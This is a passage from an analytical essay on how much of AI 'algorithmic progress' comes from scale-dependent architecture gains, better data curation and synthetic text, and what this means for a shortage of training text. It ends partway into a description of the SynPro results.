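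Ho and colleagues (2025) avoided part of the problem by measuring k within a family of Llama models, but the estimate of the yearly rise in b still comes from comparing different laboratories. Whitfill would prefer to address the problem by running experiments.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to try to trace the historical gain to specific innovations. They took the 2024 estimate to mean a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

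The researchers first trained a tiny modern language model, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components saved little compute. A newer activation function, for example, saved 15 per cent, and newer learning-rate schedules saved under 5 per cent. The gains also didn't multiply. Four improvements should together have given a 3.4-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.3-fold. An old component probably does worse in a modern model than it did alongside other components of its time, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the value of the newer ones.

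The big gain came from the architecture. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. In a Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token can draw directly on every earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16. The Transformer's advantage is therefore *scale-dependent*, meaning that it grows with training compute.

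They took 1.9 as the loss of a perfect predictor and fitted these curves to the rest of the loss:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4:

| Transformer's training compute (operations) | Compute an LSTM would need to match it |
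|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 times |
| 10^18 | 90 times |
| 10^21 | 1,300 times |
| 10^23 | 8,000 times |

The experiments cover only the top of this table. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 operations. The 26-fold figure implies an LSTM trained with about 8 × 10^17, so even that figure seems to require extending the LSTM's line beyond the experiments. The last row extends it much further, and Grok 4's training run was larger than any in the table.

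Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year, including the smaller improvements and a factor of two, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the Transformer and a new balance between model size and text, accounted for 89 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, about 2.1-fold a year, with 88 per cent from the same two changes. Making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger gives a total of between 485- and 35,860-fold, or 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. This range does not account for the possibility that LSTMs would have scaled better with as many years of tuning as Transformers have had.

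On the original figures, the total grew from 6,930-fold in 2023 to 21,400-fold in 2025, while the part that doesn't depend on scale was about 2.5-fold in both years. The total tripled without requiring any new invention, because developers were training larger Transformers, which were compared with ever larger LSTMs that nobody would build. A comparison with an ordinary Transformer would have shown no progress over those two years. Steven Byrnes therefore argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the reported halving of compute needs every eight months is mostly an artefact. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance of model size and training text, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amount to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year, though he says he is far from an expert.

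Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the rate at about fourfold a year in 2025. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60, they may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at full use would be counting that gain twice.

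Other evidence suggests that scale dependence is real but leaves its size uncertain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, far below the hundreds or thousands that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which mixture-of-experts models gained 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, with the gain still growing. If so, a constant factor of two understates how much of the progress depended on scale.

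### A compute saving that uses more text

The new balance between size and text is the Chinchilla result of 2022. Until then many developers followed a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, which put most additional compute into larger models. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, it prescribes

D = 46,000 × C^0.27

tokens for C operations. Chinchilla's rule makes the amount of text grow roughly as C^0.5. At 2 × 10^23 operations, the two rules lead to very different models:

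| Rule | Training compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 2 × 10^23 | 370 billion | 90 billion |
| Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10^23 | 41 billion | 820 billion |
| Chinchilla, matching the Kaplan model's loss | about 2 × 10^22 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at this scale, changing the rule cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold. The last row shows that a developer can reach the old loss with a tenth of the compute only by using nearly three times as much text. A developer who uses the same compute as before to train a better model needs nine times as much text.

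One of the two changes behind most of the measured progress therefore increased the demand for text. The other change, the switch to the Transformer, probably did save text. If both architectures use the same number of tokens per parameter, then by the square-root rule, a 26-fold saving of compute at the same loss means about a fivefold saving of text. But developers have already made that switch, so they can't repeat the saving.

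### A contest with fixed data

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest that began in 2024, measures how fast algorithms alone are reducing training time, with hardware and data held fixed. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model may use about 124 million parameters for each token, as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 did in 2019. Every contestant trains on the same dataset, so nobody can win by finding better text. Each record includes its code and training curve.

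By 2026 the contestants had cut the operations needed for training roughly 30-fold. This accounted for most of the improvement in running time, while better use of the chips added only about a 1.1-fold gain. The contest started from a reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so one can treat the whole gain as seven years of progress, or about 1.6-fold a year.

This rate may be the most relevant one to the data shortage, because the contest roughly measures reductions in training text as well as compute. The model's size hardly changes, and training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so most of a 30-fold cut in operations has to come from training on fewer tokens.

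The rate is still rough. AI assistants estimated the operation counts from the contest's records. The contestants set all their records within about two years, so spreading the gain over seven assumes that the 2024 starting point was no more efficient than the training methods of 2019. Contestants also tune their runs to reach one loss on one small model, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger ones, so 1.6 could be too high for large models. But it could also be too low, because a contest at a fixed small size can't measure gains that appear only at larger scale.

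### If the text stops growing

When training text is scarce, it matters a great deal whether efficiency gains are measured at a fixed scale or a growing one. Forethought compares the two using figures from Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With training compute held at 10^18 operations, the gain was only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of it came from the switch to the Transformer. Spread over the longer period from 2012 to 2023, a 155-fold gain is about 1.6-fold a year, close to the rate from the speedrun.

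A developer short of text can still buy more compute, so it would not be confined to the slower rate at once. But Gundlach and colleagues gave larger models more text in their experiments, and their extrapolation assumes that this continues. When the amount of text is fixed, the loss approaches a floor as compute increases, and nobody has measured how the gap between an older and a newer method changes near their floors. If the newer method has the lower floor, the older one can't match it with any amount of compute, so the gain in compute efficiency becomes infinite. If the floors are the same, both methods end up with nearly the same loss. In either case, compute efficiency is no longer a good measure of how quickly models are improving.

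Running out of training text would partly reverse the Chinchilla gain. If a developer runs out at 20 tokens per parameter and then uses ten times the compute to train a larger model, that model will have only 2 tokens per parameter, which is closer to the balance that Kaplan's rule prescribed. Training on the same text more than once only delays this reversal.

The contribution of better methods, *m* in the earlier notation, would therefore fall along with the contribution of scaling. The developer would keep the advantage the Transformer already gives her, but that advantage would grow more slowly or stop growing. Estimates such as threefold or tenfold a year include the growth in that advantage.

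Software progress would not necessarily drop all the way to its fixed-scale rate, for two reasons. First, Forethought points out that each new scale may make different improvements possible, so the few found at small scale are a poor guide to how many remain. Second, Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that, and he thinks better data is a likelier cause.

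### What happens after pretraining

Developers now put much of their effort into *post-training*, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason in steps and solve problems. The eight-month halving, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction and the speedrun are all based on loss, so they leave out these gains, because reasoning and reinforcement learning make a model more capable without lowering its loss.

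Estimates that use test scores, such as MIRI's, include some of the gains from post-training. But turning those gains into a rate of software progress requires knowing how much compute post-training used, which developers seldom publish. If a developer doubles the compute for reinforcement learning and outsiders count only pretraining, the better scores look like a gain in efficiency, even though they came partly from the extra compute. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

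Only scattered figures exist for post-training. Epoch AI's list includes a 2023 estimate that individual techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. It also includes an estimate that the first reasoning models' gains on difficult science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Anthropic has given an informal figure of a threefold gain per year without explaining it. A one-time tenfold gain can't be converted into a yearly rate without knowing how often such gains occur, and reasoning models are only one case.

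## How much of that software progress was better data?

Estimates of software progress count better data as well as better algorithms, and the two have different consequences when text is scarce. Suppose a developer discards the worst nine tenths of a web crawl, and a model trained on the rest matches her previous model's test scores with a third of the compute. Researchers who compare test scores with compute would record a threefold gain in software. But she can't repeat that gain by selecting the best pages again, and she now has a tenth as much text. If the gain had come from a new optimizer, she would still have the whole crawl. So if past gains came mostly from better selection of web text, they drew on the same finite stock that is now running short and aren't an independent remedy for the shortage.

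Selection, or *curation*, is one way to get better data. Developers also pay experts to write worked examples and use models to generate text. These methods add to the stock of data but require spending on wages or compute. Arguments about data's share of progress often mix selecting existing data with creating new data.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows of for this view.

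Millidge says that from 2022 to 2024, developers mainly made their models bigger and their datasets bigger and better, while the core architecture and training method stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. He also points to how much developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from the big AI developers, as far as he could tell.

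Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient. To Ho, the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

These comparisons are suggestive, but they aren't measurements, and Millidge admits that he argues mostly from experience. Qwen3 was trained on far more text than Llama 2, so part of its lead comes from the quantity of data, which counts as scaling, not software progress. Developers' spending on expert data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves them.

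Better data can account for most of a model's benchmark gains without improving the model as much at anything else. Millidge himself compares the improvement in models to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and a modern model to a child whose parents have coached them for one exam since birth. He suspects, for example, that Llama 2 retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008.

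To measure data's share, he proposed training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on the data of each year, with equal compute.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a small-scale version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule) and one public corpus of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from scrapes of the whole web.

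They trained models using combinations of these at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. Every run used the same tokenizer. For each combination and budget, they tried several ways of splitting the compute between model size and number of tokens, and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus.

Loss can't be used to rank models trained on different corpora, because each model best predicts text that resembles its own training data. Patel and Han therefore compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They plotted score against compute and measured each newer version's gain in compute efficiency, which they call a *compute multiplier*, at a score the older version had reached.

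| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10^19 operations | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The figure of 15 comes from compounding the joint yearly rate over six years. By these numbers, newer data saved more than three times as much compute as newer recipes. Patel and Han repeated the runs behind the curves at least three times with different random starting points. They think the recipe figure is less certain than its error bars imply, because they could do only limited tuning of settings such as the learning rate.

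They also scored all 49 pairs of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 operations, once each, and fitted

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This sum explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The remaining 12 per cent is noise or interaction, such as a recipe that works unusually well with one corpus. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

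That holds for scores, but the compute savings overlap. If they were independent, together they would cut compute by a factor of 44 (12.0 × 3.7), about three times the joint figure of 15. For a developer who already had the 2025 corpus, adopting the 2025 recipe would therefore cut compute by only a further factor of 1.25 (15/12). For one who already had the recipe, adopting the corpus would cut it by a factor of about four.

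The Shapley value, which economists use to divide joint profits, is a fair way to divide an overlapping gain. It averages each part's contribution over both orders (corpus first or recipe first) on a logarithmic scale. If the multipliers for changing only the corpus and only the recipe are both measured from the 2019 recipe and corpus, the corpus contributes about 7-fold and the recipe about 2.1-fold. Data then accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the gain on that scale. But the total gain, 1.57-fold a year, is little more than half the widely quoted 2.8-fold.

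### Small runs and easy questions

Grok 4's training took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. None of the corpora ran out, so Patel and Han measured the value of better text when the amount of text hardly mattered.

They suspect that better data helps large models less. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad pages, whereas a large one may be able to absorb nearly everything and still learn from the good ones. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 versions of Common Crawl text by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a model rewrite it, then trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The choice of version changed the exponents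 of the scaling law as well as its constants, so the saving from better data depends on scale. The best version in small runs could fall behind in larger ones, and the ranking also depended on whether compute or text was the limit. The 12-fold saving was measured at one scale, so it could be much higher or lower at Grok 4's.

The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a later corpus than OpenWebText, combines 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and code. It did worse than OpenWebText in the experiment, probably because those sources help little with general multiple-choice questions. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal or programming skill.

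The experiment supports Millidge on curation, but it used only one recipe and one corpus, which can't represent everything researchers learned in a year. More importantly, it leaves out expert-written examples and synthetic data, which are central to his argument.

It also captures little of what may be the main achievement of model research, making large runs possible. At large scale, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend much of their time waiting for data. Many advances since 2019 remove these obstacles, but they have little value in a run small enough for GPT-2's recipe to work well. Without them, a developer might not be able to train a model of Grok 4's size at a reasonable cost.

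### Loss and test scores give different answers

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data can't explain the estimated halving of required compute every eight months. That estimate uses loss on standard bodies of text, and better training text lowers that loss only slightly. He thinks data contributes much more to test scores and usefulness, since otherwise companies would not spend billions of dollars a year on it.

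He illustrates this with nanochat, a small open model that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained for about $73. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
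| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes offers them only to show that his account is plausible. His factor of 8 is a guess. It is close to the 7-fold share that the Patel and Han figures imply for data, but the agreement means little because the tests and dates differ.

A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as a large gain that didn't come from synthetic or targeted data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's private training collection held about 20 times as much book text as the public corpus used to train the newer models. Better-tuned training at DeepMind would explain the result equally well, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

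Some readers also drew conclusions about data from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on LSTMs and Transformers. Their original total fell short of the gain they set out to explain by a factor of about 3.2, and they named data selection as one possible source of the difference. If better data explained the whole difference, it would have contributed only about 11 per cent a year. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has cautioned against this reading. The team does not claim that data must explain the difference, and it measured loss, which has no simple relation to performance on tasks. He thinks many specific changes have each improved specific capabilities, and that these improvements are hard to add up in one unit.

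Data's share seems to grow as the test becomes more specialised. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the most efficient tenth of the major developers' models used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth, after adjusting for developer and release date. On hard competition mathematics, the ratio was 186. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Choosing training data to suit is an obvious way to do that, but the analysis can't separate the effect of data from that of other choices.

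### What the copies of GPT-2 used

Karpathy's earlier attempts to reproduce GPT-2 show how easily a saving in compute can be mistaken for a saving in text. By his estimate, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. He trained his copy on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and it needed fewer than 30 billion tokens to reach the same accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. This looks like a three- to fourfold gain from better data.

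However, OpenAI's collection contained only about 10 billion distinct tokens, and the model was probably trained on each of them around ten times. Karpathy's copy was trained on each of its tokens once. It therefore needed less than a third of the compute, but it may have used nearly three times as much distinct text, which is a disadvantage for a developer short of text.

The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, shows a larger apparent gain. Its copy needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, a tenfold saving if the original also trained on 100 billion. But the original would then have trained on about 800 tokens per parameter, 40 times the compute-optimal ratio. At that stage, each further token improves a model very little, so slightly better text can replace a large number of tokens.

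Hans Gundlach takes such evidence to mean that how developers use data has mattered more than the data itself. He argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with a larger dataset of similar quality, fewer passes over it, and a better balance between model size and the amount of text. He guesses that better data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, made training two to four times as efficient over the period.

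The repeated passes probably explain less of the saving than this suggests. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten passes over a text are worth one pass over 7.8 times as much fresh text, so OpenAI's 100 billion tokens were worth about 78 billion fresh ones. Repetition accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The rest must come from better text, better training methods and the balance between model size and text, and the copies don't show how much each contributed. They also share the weakness of the OLMES results, since educational pages may suit HellaSwag better than they suit most other uses.

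### The short lag of open models

Patel also argues that data must be driving most of the progress, because companies that are behind catch up quickly. Epoch AI reported that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. A company that is behind can query a rival's model through its public interface and train on the answers, but it can't see the rival's learning rates or small architecture changes. If those were driving most of the progress, he reasons, catching up would be harder than it is.

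Rivals can catch up with a leading developer through distillation, which means training on its model's answers, however the leader got ahead. Suppose the leader improved its model only through a secret change of architecture. The model's answers would still be better, and a rival could still train on them. We therefore can't infer from a short lag how much of the leader's progress came from data, algorithms or compute.

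Training methods also spread more easily than the argument assumes. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, publish detailed accounts of theirs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period they studied. This figure includes data methods as well as algorithms, so it doesn't show which of the two spread faster.

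Compute is a third possibility. The same analysis attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the highest-scoring models to their training compute. If that is right, companies mostly catch up by buying more chips. But the researchers calculate compute as 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), so some of the effect they attribute to compute comes from more data. Whitfill's objection applies here too, since laboratories with better software may also buy more compute.

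Differences between companies offer some support for Patel. Mertens and colleagues find that Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's best-known models in those years were the Phi series, small models trained largely on textbook-like material written by larger models. DeepSeek is better known for its architecture. This fits the view that data matters most for small models, though the comparison leaves out the compute used for the larger models that wrote Phi's material.

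Distillation probably helped open developers keep up, as Ho also thinks, but it can't account for all the rapid software progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### How far curation can go

Better selection has sometimes increased the stock of usable data, as it did between the 2022 and 2024 estimates by Villalobos and colleagues. But once a filter has found most of the good pages in a crawl, a better filter can find only the few that remain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best material that developers can get from human experts and their work. Filtering can raise a dataset's average quality towards that ceiling but not beyond it. Forethought adds that data in many fields has already moved close to the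 ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect of reaching it may be small.

A second limit applies sooner, because a strict filter leaves less text and a larger training run must repeat it more often. Suppose 100 trillion tokens of web text are usable and a developer can train on all of them or only on the best tenth. The table is based on an assumed 20 tokens per parameter and Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text. The last column shows how many average tokens each selected token must match in value for the strict filter to be worthwhile.

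| Training compute (operations) | Tokens needed | Passes over the best tenth | Passes over all the text | Break-even worth of a selected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 6 billion | less than 1 | less than 1 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 4 | less than 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 41 | 4 | 2.5 |
| without limit | without limit | without limit | without limit | 10 |

In the third row, 41 passes over the best tenth are worth about 150 trillion fresh tokens, while four passes over everything are worth about 380 trillion. The selected text therefore has to be worth about 2.5 times as much per token to break even. If it is worth two to four times as much, as Gundlach guesses for the improvement since GPT-2, strict filtering is clearly worthwhile at Grok 4's scale but may not be at a hundred times that scale. The developer would then loosen the filter and lose some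 of the gain, and with overtraining this would happen at a smaller scale.

The Patel and Han experiment belongs in the first row, where selection has no downside. Most of the newer corpora they tested are selections from Common Crawl, and they acknowledge that this kind of progress uses up a finite stock. The 1.51-fold yearly gain from data is therefore a poor guide to how much curation can help a developer that already uses most of the good web text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that automated researchers could quickly find better filters by training small models on different selections. If the crawl is fixed, better filters would mostly mean that developers reach the limit sooner.

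*Distinguishing progress in data and algorithms*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, describes a fuller experiment that would combine old and new data with old and new algorithms at several scales and divide the gain by the Shapley method. It would also train one recipe on a dataset from each year from 2014 to 2026. To settle what this means for the data shortage, the researchers would have to make some runs long enough to exhaust the filtered corpora and report savings in distinct tokens as well as in compute. They would also need harder tests than OLMES and separate results for expert-written and model-written text. If the gain from curation shrinks once the best pages have to be repeated, past rates of software progress overstate what developers can expect from the same crawl. If the gain persists, better selection has reduced the amount of text needed as well as the compute.

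## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

Better selection can only find good pages that already exist. A developer can also have a model write new ones. Sutskever and Musk both named such synthetic data as a way past the shortage, though it is not obvious why it should work.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection of text and then has it write a million pages. Everything the model knows about the world comes from that collection. If no document in it gives the year in which a certain bridge opened, the model can only guess. Information theory has a general statement of this, the *data processing inequality*. Let W be the world, D the human text, and S the text from a model that has learned only from D. Then

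I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; S) measures how much one could find out about W by studying S. The new pages can't hold more information about the world than the old ones did.

However, the inequality limits the information a text contains, and a model may learn much less than that. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows only the rules needs a lot of work to find it. Language models also fail to learn much of what their training text contains, which is why ensembles and stronger weight decay could lower the loss without any new text.

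### Where a gain can come from

A model can restate a fact in another form. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) give the example of a sentence about where and when the Delphi method, a way of polling experts, originated. Their system turns the sentence into a question and answer about the method's origin. A model trained only on the original sentence may be able to complete it and still fail to answer the question.

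Checking a model's output can add information. The checker might be a program that runs code, a stronger model or a person. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of mathematics problems right, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of the correct solutions and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the checker keeps 19 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so 83 per cent of those it keeps are correct. The inequality no longer applies, because the selected text depends on the checker as well as on D.

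A model can also use computation to work out what a text leaves out. A textbook often skips steps between one equation and the next. If a model writes those steps out, a later model can learn them directly.

In distillation, the teacher model's text may contain facts missing from the student's training data, because the teacher learned from other text. This helps a developer with little data, but it adds no knowledge to the field as a whole, and the developer with the strongest model has no better teacher to use.

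### Model collapse

Synthetic text can also lose information. In a simple example, a model trains on a million documents, in which some rare subjects have only one document each. It learns exactly how common each subject is, then writes a million new documents by drawing subjects at random at those rates. Each later model does the same, training only on the previous model's documents. A subject with one document has a (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or 37 per cent, chance of having none in the next generation. After that it can't return, because no later model has seen it.

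| Generations | Subjects lost, one document each | Subjects lost, ten documents each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

These imaginary models make no mistakes, so chance alone accounts for the losses. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, made the problem widely known. It describes an early stage of *model collapse*, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which it confuses concepts and its output loses most of its variety. In the paper's best-known example, each model learned from the previous model's output, and the ninth generation answered a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

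In that example and in the table, each generation's text replaces the text before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares this with adding synthetic data to the original human data. The error grows with every generation when synthetic data replaces the old data, but soon levels off when the data accumulates.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose a "model" only estimates the average height of a population from n people, and call the variance of its error 1. If each later generation sees only n heights invented by the previous one, it adds another 1, so the variance after G generations is G. Now suppose each generation averages over all the data so far. The newest batch is only 1/G of the total, so its random error moves the estimate by only 1/G as much and adds 1/G² to the variance. The total is

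1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This number gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. After ten generations, the variance is 10 with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation. But the synthetic heights never help: the estimate is best with the human data alone, and accumulation only limits the damage.

Later theoretical papers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the harm generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing, and that it is worse for larger models when the synthetic data differs a lot from the real data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. The survey *Reviewing Model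 Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

Part of the disagreement comes from what training on synthetic data is compared with. A simulation in *Strong Model Collapse* fixes the total at 500 examples, so every synthetic example displaces a real one. But a developer who has run out of human text has to compare training on that text alone with training on the same text plus synthetic text.

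Rewriting also avoids the loss shown in the table. If a model rewrites every document in a collection, rare subjects remain because the subjects come from people. The rewritten text can still drift from its source. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning and found that only 42 per cent stayed in the same group after an ordinary small model rewrote them. When they trained the rewriter to be faithful to its source, 99 per cent stayed in the same group, though its output was still somewhat more predictable than human text.

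### Rewritten web text in pretraining

The largest controlled comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Meta. The team trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from Common Crawl, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from scratch on topics taken from the crawl.

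| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | no faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web | same loss 5 to 10 times faster, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | notably higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | worse |

Models usually learned best when rewritten text made up about 30 per cent of their training data. On this evidence, synthetic text can supplement human text but not replace it. Kang and colleagues also saw no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, though the results with synthetic textbooks were closer to what the theory of collapse predicts. They tested only one generation of synthetic data, so they didn't measure what happens when models learn from the output of models that themselves learned from synthetic text.

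The five- to tenfold speed-up is measured against unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so developers who already filter their text will probably gain less. Fitted curves suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data-curation company DatologyAI mixed 40 per cent synthetic text with 60 per cent RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of this mixture matched the test scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speed-up. But DatologyAI made the synthetic text by rewriting carefully selected pages from a different, better collection, so the speed-up includes the benefit of choosing better source pages.

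In the same experiments, rewriting pages from RedPajama itself as questions and answers raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 53.5 to 55.3 per cent, while DatologyAI's full method raised it to 60.8 per cent. This simple rewriting therefore accounts for about a quarter of the full method's gain. The rest comes from selection and more varied rewriting, in unknown proportions.

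Using a larger model to rewrite text doesn't necessarily produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters wrote more useful text than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion did no better and wrote worse encyclopedia-style text. *BeyondWeb* reports little improvement beyond 3 billion. If the benefit came mainly from the rewriting model's knowledge, the largest model should have helped most. *BeyondWeb* also reports that summarising web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a large model wrote from scratch. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting information in a denser or clearer form.

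### Rewriting compared with repetition

A developer short of text can train on the same text several times, so rewrites by a model are useful only if they work better than repetition. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a sequel to the 2025 study of training with unlimited compute. They first found the best number of passes and the best weight decay for training a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text. Then they had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document 32 times.

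Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on unseen web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about the same as training on 1.48 times as much human text would have. More rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. The collection had 164,000 documents, with about 32 rewrites of each at an average of 708 tokens, so the model wrote about 3.7 billion tokens. These lowered the loss about as much as 96 million extra human tokens would have, which means it took about 39 synthetic tokens to match one human token.

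The arrangement of the text mattered too. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the saving from 1.48 to 1.64 times. The best method split each document into pieces, had Llama explain how each later piece followed from what came before, and inserted these explanations into the original. This gave a saving of 1.80 times, and the saving had not clearly levelled off at 32 explanations per document.

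Yu and Xiong report much larger savings with a system they call SynPro. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite documents clearly and faithfully, and to favour text from which the model in training still had something to learn. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and added a new round of text. They gave each model a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of human text and measured what it learned by its average score on nine tests:

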